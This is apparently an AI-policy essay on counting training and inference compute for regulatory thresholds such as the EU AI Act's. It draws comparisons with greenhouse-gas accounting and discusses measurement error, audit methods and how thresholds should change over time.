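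Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that developers would rely heavily on extra inference, because it makes every request more expensive. Falling costs have weakened that objection. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google cut the energy its Gemini assistant used for a typical text prompt by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

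### Training, customers and the lab's own agents

Developers also run models during training, to attempt reinforcement learning tasks or write synthetic data. Erben and colleagues count some of this inference as training, including AlphaGo Zero's searches, but exclude later users' inference from a threshold aimed at developers. Ord describes how a lab can use inference to train more capable models. The lab lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to give the same answers directly, and repeats the process with the new model. The resulting models keep the added capability even when users ask for quick answers.

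The compute used for customers' inference depends on how many people use the model and how heavily they use it. The developer can set a default length for the model's reasoning, but a customer can ask the same question a thousand times or build an agent that runs all night. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, it may never know how much compute other people use to run the model.

The compute used by a lab's own agents is the hardest for outsiders to see. These agents may write code, run experiments or operate the company's systems, using a model that no customer has tried. Ord warns that labs could greatly improve their best models this way without outsiders knowing. He thought the AI Act required oversight only once a company deployed a model in the EU. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the Act also applies to internal use, with narrow exceptions, but says nobody has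 worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

None of the threshold regimes in Ansari's survey imposes duties on inference, and California's SB 53, which the survey omits, doesn't count inference either.

### When use overtakes training

Training a dense model, which uses all its P parameters for every token, takes about 6 × P × D operations for D tokens, and running it on T tokens takes about 2 × P × T. The two are equal when

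2 × P × T = 6 × P × D, so T = 3 × D

Whatever the model's size, use overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

The model in the sample disclosure had 100 billion parameters, 9.2 trillion pre-training tokens and forecast usage of a trillion tokens a day. Inference would exceed its pre-training compute after 28 days, and would exceed the full 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP counted under EU rules after 55 days. For simplicity, Ord's calculation omits the factors of six for training and two for inference, so it puts the crossover at D inference tokens instead of 3 × D, where D is the number of training tokens. He reports that inference compute usually exceeds training compute for leading commercial models.

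A large compute total doesn't show that a model is more capable. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy used 100 times more compute per task, the same chips could run only 1% as many, so 10,000 copies reasoning at length would use as many FLOP per day as a million copies giving quick answers. The million copies might be better at flooding the internet with fake reviews, and the 10,000 at finding a flaw in a bank's software.

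### Emissions from products in use

The closest parallel in emissions accounting is category 11 of Scope 3, the use of sold products, which covers emissions over a product's whole expected life. A company that sells a gas heater likely to emit 200 kilograms of CO2 a year for ten years adds two tonnes to its account in the year of sale.

Software fits this rule badly. A member of the Protocol's working group complained that the standard and its guidance contradict each other on software emissions (GHG Protocol, *Scope 3 TWG Phase 2 Meeting Minutes*, 2026). One proposal would make companies count the energy needed to run web-based software. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* slides (2026) also mention the possibility of counting emissions each year or by actual usage, instead of forecasting them for a whole lifetime. As of April, the group was still unsure whether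 some emissions linked to intangible products belonged in category 11 or in the proposed category 16 (GHG Protocol slides, 2026).

When a lab serves a model from its own data centre, the emissions from the electricity fall under the lab's Scope 2. If a customer downloads the same model and runs it at home, the emissions would fall under the lab's Scope 3, if the lab counted them at all. A compute account should therefore record who ran the model. Otherwise, a lab could appear to cut its inference by getting customers to run the model themselves.

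The working group also disagreed about responsibility for emissions that a product affects but doesn't produce. A thermostat uses very little electricity but can change how much energy a house uses. Some members wanted to count emissions that a company can "influence", because a test based on control would let companies opt out too easily. The Protocol's staff replied that influence is a matter of degree. A rule on inference would have the same difficulty, since a developer influences how long its model reasons but doesn't control how many times a customer runs it.

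### Per prompt, per token or per task

The Google paper by Elsworth and colleagues shows how much a figure for AI use depends on its boundary and unit. It puts the energy for the median Gemini text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours, and the rest comes from ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the chips, in Google's most efficient data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

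The Decoder pointed out that the figure excluded training and the networks that carry data between machines. According to Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*, the researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao criticised Google's estimate of five drops of water per prompt for leaving out water used by power stations. Ren said Google was "just hiding the critical information", as quoted in PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*. That seems unfair about the estimate's boundary, which Google's paper sets out in detail. The objection to using only the market-based method for carbon is stronger. The paper gives 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt after crediting Google's clean energy purchases. The total would be about 0.09 grams with the location-based factor, which the paper also provides.

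A median can also understate total energy use. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models, and reports the average for the model that served the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a few very demanding prompts can distort an average, which makes sense for telling a typical user how much energy a question uses. But a regulator may care most about those demanding prompts. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and a long agent task uses 100, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the total is 124, about five times the result of multiplying the median by the number of prompts.

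Other companies report in different units. OpenAI's chief executive said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours but didn't explain how he measured it, while Mistral reported emissions for a 400-token response. Elsworth and colleagues found that two published methods gave energy figures that differed by a factor of about six for the same model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

In life-cycle assessment, this is a dispute over the functional unit, the unit of service for which impacts are reported. Bashir and colleagues compare several candidates. Requests are easy to count, but one can take at least six times as much energy as another on the same model. Tokens work better for text but don't apply to images or sound, and a short answer may follow a lot of hidden reasoning. Seconds of chip time track compute more closely but mean little to customers. They recommend tokens for services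 that handle only text and chip time for comparisons across different kinds of model.

A regulator trying to judge capability needs a different unit from these, and the most useful is compute per task, measured at the highest setting a user could realistically afford. Extra inference improves a model's performance on a problem only when it is used on that problem. A trillion tokens spread over a billion conversations show that a model is popular, but they don't show that it is dangerous, as a billion tokens used on one piece of malware might.

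Bashir and colleagues also show what happens when accountants divide a model's training emissions by the number of requests it will ever serve and add the result to each request. If they count only the final training run, training makes up 94% of each request's emissions for a large model serving 10 million requests a day, and 2% at 10 billion requests a day. The result also depends on a forecast of how long the model will stay in service. The models Bashir and colleagues examined stayed in service for between 13 months and more than two years.

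Dividing a model's training emissions across its uses helps someone choose the cleaner of two services. It would make no sense to divide training compute this way for a training threshold, because using a model doesn't use up its abilities.

### A multiplier, a second threshold or disclosure

A multiplier on training compute would catch small models that reason for a long time. Suppose a model's ordinary answer takes 500 tokens and its developer sells a setting that uses 50,000. By Ord's conversion rate, using 100 times more compute for inference is equivalent to using about 25 times more for training, so a model trained with more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP would cross the EU's threshold.

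That calculation is too uncertain to decide anyone's legal duties. Ord says a tenfold increase in inference is often worth about a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase could therefore be worth 10 to 100 times the training compute, so the training compute of the smallest model covered could be anywhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The rule would also miss customers who run a low-compute setting thousands of times. If it counted what customers could do, about 700 times more inference would bring a model trained with 10^23 FLOP up to the threshold, by Ord's exchange rate. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that hundreds of models already exceed 10^23 FLOP, which would make enforcement difficult.

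Ord's more basic objection is that training thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use a model. He suggests lowering the training threshold, for example from the 10^26 FLOP in US rules to 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would be easier to apply than a multiplier, although he concedes that it would add complexity and make the threshold less clear-cut. As more developers train their models to reason, it would also come closer to a threshold of 10^24 for all models.

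A separate threshold for total deployed compute would cover models with wide reach and large groups of agents inside a lab. It would miss a model that someone uses only once, to cause terrible harm. It would also treat very different models alike. A spam filter with a billion parameters that reads 100 trillion tokens a month uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A secret model with 100 billion parameters uses the same amount if its agents process a trillion tokens inside a lab. Counting users would measure reach more directly, and the AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it.

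Some proposed international agreements would limit computing speed instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists two that would license or monitor computing above 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, and ban it above 10^19 and 10^20. The lowest threshold is about the speed of 320 A100 chips at full capacity. A speed limit wouldn't need to distinguish training from inference, because chips run at the same speed for either. But Ord points out that companies can spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, so a limit on each data centre could miss a large group of agents running across several centres.

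Disclosure alone would not require an exchange rate. The inference row in the sample disclosure could be split into two, one for customers and one for the developer's own staff and agents, with a note of the most compute the model can use on one task. Inference used for training would stay in the training rows. All four providers that Ansari examined already record tokens for each request and report reasoning tokens separately, mainly for billing. A monthly total would also be less intrusive than monitoring users' requests, because it would reveal nothing about individual conversations.

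Disclosure would miss most use of downloaded models, because their developers can't see it. According to Ord, the risk is somewhat smaller when a stolen or downloaded model needs enormous inference, since it is less useful to someone without many chips. Publishing totals also wouldn't impose safety duties on a small model that became dangerous through long reasoning. To cover such models, regulators would have to test them with a large inference budget and act on the results.

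On current evidence, disclosure combined with such tests is the best of these options for inference run by customers. The case for a legal trigger is stronger for a lab's own agents, because outsiders can't try the model. That trigger would fit better in a company-level rule than in one based on a model's training total, since the agents may run on several models at once.

Experiments could show whether a multiplier is worth reconsidering. Researchers could test models trained by the same method with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on the same dangerous tasks, giving each model 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the usual inference. A multiplier would be reasonable if 100 times more inference consistently improved results as much as 20 to 30 times more training, but no single multiplier would work if it matched 3 times more training in virology and 300 times more in hacking. To judge a threshold for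 total deployed compute, regulators could compare developers' monthly totals with their incident reports. They would have little reason to use the totals as a trigger if capability tests and user numbers predicted serious incidents just as well.

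## Measurement error, audits and moving the threshold

Even when a rule specifies which operations count, developers still estimate the total, either from chip time or from the size of the model and its training data. The assumptions behind either estimate can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold, so a regulator has to decide how much error to accept and who checks the figure.

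### Two estimates of one training run

The European Commission applies the hardware formula, C = N × L × H × U, to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA A100s. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 50%, the result is

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate for this training run is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. The chip-hours came from the model's published documentation, but the utilisation was assumed. Erben and colleagues say that language-model training usually achieves between 20% and 60%, which would put this run between 4.3 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation, though the developer can measure it.

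The Commission applies the architecture formula, C ≈ 6 × P × D, to a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained 164 times over on a dataset of 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in all:

6 × 2.6 × 10^9 × 10^13 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Each pass over the data counts toward the total, because the computer does the work again. Someone who entered only the size of the dataset would get a total 164 times too small.

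Parameter counts can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. The formula multiplies parameters by training tokens and then by six, so with 14.8 trillion tokens the correct total is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, six times the EU's main threshold. The formula works well for models that use all their parameters for each token. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the totals differed by about 6%.

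They also compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Some of the gap comes from what each method covers. Chip logs include everything the hardware did, including recomputation, which the Commission lets providers leave out. The architecture formula misses any training that people forget to enter.

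### Averages and small omissions

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both estimates and that the geometric mean decide whether the model crosses the threshold. If the estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be

√(8 × 10^24 × 1.12 × 10^25) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The model would stay below the EU's main threshold even though one estimate was above it. (An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.3 × 10^24.)

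Averaging makes sense if both figures are good-faith estimates with random errors. It works badly if the hardware figure is higher because it includes a run that the provider left out of the other figure, since the average then still excludes part of that run's compute. A regulator would do better to ask about the missing 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP before averaging. Erben and colleagues agree that a large gap should prompt questions, but the only gap they describe as implausible is more than tenfold. That limit is far too loose, since they also cite research in which the two methods never differed by more than a factor of two.

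Another of their rules would spare providers from tracking small items in detail by letting them certify that everything they had not itemised came to less than 20% of the total. The regulator could still ask about a particular technique. They chose 20% by rounding up the error that remains after averaging, which is about 18%. But random errors can raise or lower a total, while omissions always lower it. They argue that 20% rarely matters because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. That is true of most models, but not of those close enough to a threshold that their developers have a reason to dispute the count.

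### What the 30% margin allows

The Commission adopted neither rule. Providers may use any method if, in their "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

A model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have taken 1.29 × 10^25, and one reported at 1.4 × 10^25 might be just below the threshold. A regulator can be sure which side a model is on only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above 1.43 × 10^25. If the Commission had also let providers omit 20% of the total, a model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 could have taken 1.6 × 10^25.

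The margin does not entitle a provider to subtract 30%. If a company's logs record 1.2 × 10^25, it can't honestly report 9.9 × 10^24. But it could choose the lowest defensible value for each assumption, much as carmakers found cheap ways to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon. A regulator would struggle to prove that the company had acted in bad faith.

The Commission justifies the 30% margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. That reason no longer applies once training ends. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit the chips, then send more detail after training and again when the model is final. The Commission could keep the 30% margin for the forecast and tighten it to, say, 10% for the final figure.

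### When an error is big enough to matter

Emissions accountants call an error material if it could influence the decisions of people who use the figures. In practice auditors often work with a percentage. Climate Leaders, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, gave 5% as a rule of thumb.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2004 standard advises against a minimum threshold below which companies may deliberately leave out sources, because it can lead to underestimates and because a company has to quantify a source to show that it is small. The draft revision would allow some exclusions. Besides the 5% allowance for Scope 3, companies could exclude up to 1% of Scope 1 emissions and 1% of Scope 2, according to the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025). The draft doesn't require 100% coverage because an auditor who found any unreported emission, however small, would then have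 to conclude that the company had broken the standard.

These allowances are much smaller than the 20% and 30% proposed or permitted for compute. A fixed percentage is also poorly suited to a threshold. A member of the Protocol's working group objected to one in August 2026 because an error below the percentage can still affect whether a company is found to have met its target (GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026)). Similarly, a small error in measuring compute can change the legal status of a model near the threshold but not of one well above it. Auditors should therefore check whether all the plausible errors combined could move a model across the threshold, and spend more time on models where they could.

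Auditors also offer different levels of confidence. For limited assurance, they mostly question staff and look for unusual figures, then state that they found nothing to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records and controls, then state that the report is right in all material respects. California's SB 253, as enacted in 2023, required limited assurance of Scope 1 and 2 emissions at first and reasonable assurance from 2030.

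The Greenhouse Gas Protocol doesn't require an audit. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026) reports a survey of 20 members of the relevant working group, in which 55% wanted the revised standard to give guidance on assurance and 45% wanted it to omit the subject and leave the matter to regulators. An AI regulator can decide what assurance to require. Limited assurance is probably enough for a model at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, but a model within a factor of two of the EU's main threshold should get reasonable assurance.

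### What aircraft found over the gas fields

An audit can confirm that a company followed the accepted method without detecting that the method is wrong. Methane from oil and gas sites is the best-documented example in emissions accounting.

Estimates of CO2 from burning fuel are fairly reliable, because nearly all the carbon in the fuel becomes CO2. Methane mostly escapes through leaks and faulty equipment. Companies and governments have usually estimated it by counting components such as valves and tanks and multiplying each count by an emission factor, an average leak rate taken from earlier measurements.

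*Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza, Lyon and colleagues, 2018) estimated national emissions for 2015 at 13 million tonnes, about 60% more than the government's inventory. The estimate was based on ground measurements at individual sites and checked against aircraft data. *Quantifying methane emissions from the largest oil-producing basin in the United States from space* (Zhang, Gautam, Pandey and colleagues, 2020) used satellite measurements and found that the Permian Basin was emitting more than twice as much methane as inventory methods implied.

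The largest aerial study, *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covered six regions. On average, about 3% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the government's national estimate. The regions were not a random sample, so that ratio may not hold for the whole country. In most of the surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites produced more than half of the emissions from wells. An average leak rate is likely to be too low if the original measurements included few of these sites, so companies could use the official factors honestly and still report far too little.

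Ordinary pre-training resembles burning fuel, since the arithmetic per token is fixed and the formula works well. Reinforcement learning attempts, rejected synthetic data and restarted runs are more like leaks. They are scattered across many jobs, and a few very large jobs may account for most of the compute. A lab that estimated its data generation from a typical job could miss one that used more compute than all the others.

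Labs have a measurement advantage over gas companies because their chips are already metered. A draft rule for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol would have companies use direct measurements where they already collect them and calculate emissions where they don't. The GHG Protocol reports that 22 of 28 working-group members fully supported the rule in an indicative poll. On the same principle, a lab should report compute from its logs and use formulas as a check.

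### Who can check the figure

No aircraft can count FLOP from above a data centre, so outsiders depend on records or on people with access.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Both kinds of estimate, training time and energy use, on request | Runs missing from everything the provider hands over |
| Independent auditors | The developer's logs, if their terms include compute | Work outside those terms |
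| Cloud providers | How many chips a customer used, how they were connected and for how long | What each job was for, and chips the lab owns itself |
| Employees | Why a manager classified a run as research | Projects they didn't work on |
| Evaluators inside labs | Internal systems, within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |

The Commission can check declared compute against energy records. Suppose a lab declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, trained on NVIDIA H100 chips at 40% of a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That takes about 6.3 million chip-hours. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run should have used about 9 gigawatt-hours. If the records show 14 gigawatt-hours, the chips ran for about 10 million hours. Either they achieved only 25% of their peak, which the lab can show from its logs, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP is missing from the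 declaration.

This test compares one set of the developer's records with another, so a developer that falsified both consistently would pass. Cloud companies are more independent and already collect much of the necessary data for billing. But Erben and colleagues note that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission access to cloud providers' data. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records as proof. This proof is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and a developer could also split its work among several cloud providers.

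The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 won't necessarily include recalculating compute, so regulators should put that in the auditors' instructions.

Some evaluators already work inside labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These arrangements are voluntary and meant for assessing safety, but an evaluator who already has access to internal systems could check a compute declaration against a list of training jobs fairly quickly.

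Whistleblowers offer the best chance of detecting deliberate relabelling. A company might log a run as "research", and only the people involved may know that it produced data for the next product. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. But regulators can't control when whistleblowers come forward, so they can't rely on them for routine checks.

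### Restating old figures

An accurate figure can become misleading when the counting rules change. Emissions accountants deal with this by recalculating base-year emissions. A company must choose a base year for which it has verifiable data and adopt a policy for recalculating that year's emissions, according to the Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025).

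Say a company emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2019, its base year, then bought a factory that had emitted 40,000 tonnes that year. In 2026 the combined company emits 130,000 tonnes. Its reported emissions have risen by 30%, but only because the account now includes the factory. If the company restates 2019 as 140,000 tonnes, the figures show a fall of 7%. A company also restates its base year when it significantly changes its method or discovers a significant error.

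The current standard doesn't define "significant". According to the Open Risk Manual's *Base Year GHG Emissions*, the California Climate Action Registry used a 10% threshold and counted small changes cumulatively so that companies couldn't ignore a long series of them. In August 2026, 24 of 35 members of the Protocol's working group supported recommending a threshold of no more than 5% for each scope. Some members worried about the extra cost of assurance, and one pointed out that a company that sells a plant loses credit for cleaning it up. Where old data don't exist, the draft would let companies use proxies, extrapolate back from recent years, choose a new base year or, as a last resort, state that they haven't recalculated.

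AI regulators will need something similar. If the EU began to count the training of teacher models, the declared compute of the student in the earlier distillation example would rise from 5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Declared compute across the industry would jump in the year of the change, even if labs were training exactly as before. Restating the figures for older models under the new rule would remove the jump. The restated figures would also help the Commission judge how far to raise the threshold, since a wider count effectively lowers it by a different factor for each lab.

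Labs could restate their totals easily if they kept itemised records like the sample disclosure, because they would only have to add up different rows. A lab that kept only the final number would have to guess. Restated figures should inform statistics and future thresholds, but they shouldn't create retrospective duties for a developer that followed the rules when it released its model.

### Which way the threshold should move

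Recalculation corrects for changes in what gets counted, but not for changes in what a FLOP can achieve or in how many FLOP the largest labs use. These last two changes are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions.

If the EU wants to catch every model with a certain level of ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. With required compute halving every nine months, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP would take only 1.6 × 10^24 two years later. The threshold should instead rise with the largest training runs if the EU wants to catch only the most advanced models of the day. Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used in those runs grows four- to fivefold a year, which would raise the threshold to between 1.6 × 10^26 and 2.5 × 10^26 over the same two years. The two thresholds would then be at least a hundred times apart, so lawmakers need to choose between the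 aims before anyone can use data to find the right figure.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising it to 10^26 because 10^25 would cover too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The Commission could still designate a dangerous model below the threshold, but only if it found out about the model, which is harder when the developer doesn't have to notify it.

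In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned part of that compute to training released models and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
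|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

By this forecast, raising the threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models above it by the end of 2028. The database behind the forecast includes only notable models, so the true numbers may be higher, though EU law would not cover every model in it. Such estimates are uncertain. Erben and colleagues' own forecast of the number of models above 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

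A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models much steadier. If the law covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer's duties would depend on its competitors' training runs. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 would be covered. Once a rival finished a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and an identical new model would not be covered. A 30% error in the rival's figure would move the threshold by 30% for everyone. Regulators could reduce both problems by revising the threshold on fixed dates and publishing the range they expect for the next few years, as Erben and colleagues suggest.

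The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. No commitment had followed by April 2026, when Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The threshold appears not to have changed by December.

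### How accurate the count needs to be

Reported figures need to be more accurate when more models are close to the threshold. If 20 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 3.2 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a 30% margin of error would leave the status of about five in doubt, and a 10% margin about two. The Commission could examine five models closely, so a 30% margin is tolerable for a first report if doubtful cases lead to a check. It is too loose if a model's status depends on the reported figure alone. The Commission could ask any provider that reports more than 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP for its records, without imposing the duties that come with systemic risk.

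Disputes over the boundary can matter much more than measurement error. The two ways of measuring differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, while including or excluding the teacher model's training changed the student model's total by a factor of seven. Spending heavily to shrink the margin of error from 30% to 10% would achieve little if labs still disagreed about what to include.

A first round of audits could show which problem is worse. Auditors would recalculate the compute of perhaps ten models from the original logs and divide each result by the declared figure. If the ratios were scattered evenly around one, the labs would be making honest errors, and the spread would show whether 30% is the right margin. If nine of the ten were above one, chance would be unlikely to explain it, and the auditors should look for a category that the labs were leaving out. The sample would have to include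 models declared below the threshold, because labs benefit from omitting compute when it keeps a model under the threshold.

The regulator should also give the same logs to two audit firms that don't consult each other. If both arrive at about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model declared at 9 × 10^24, the developer should explain the discrepancy. If one firm gets 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the counting rules are probably unclear, and the regulator should clarify them before it fines anyone.
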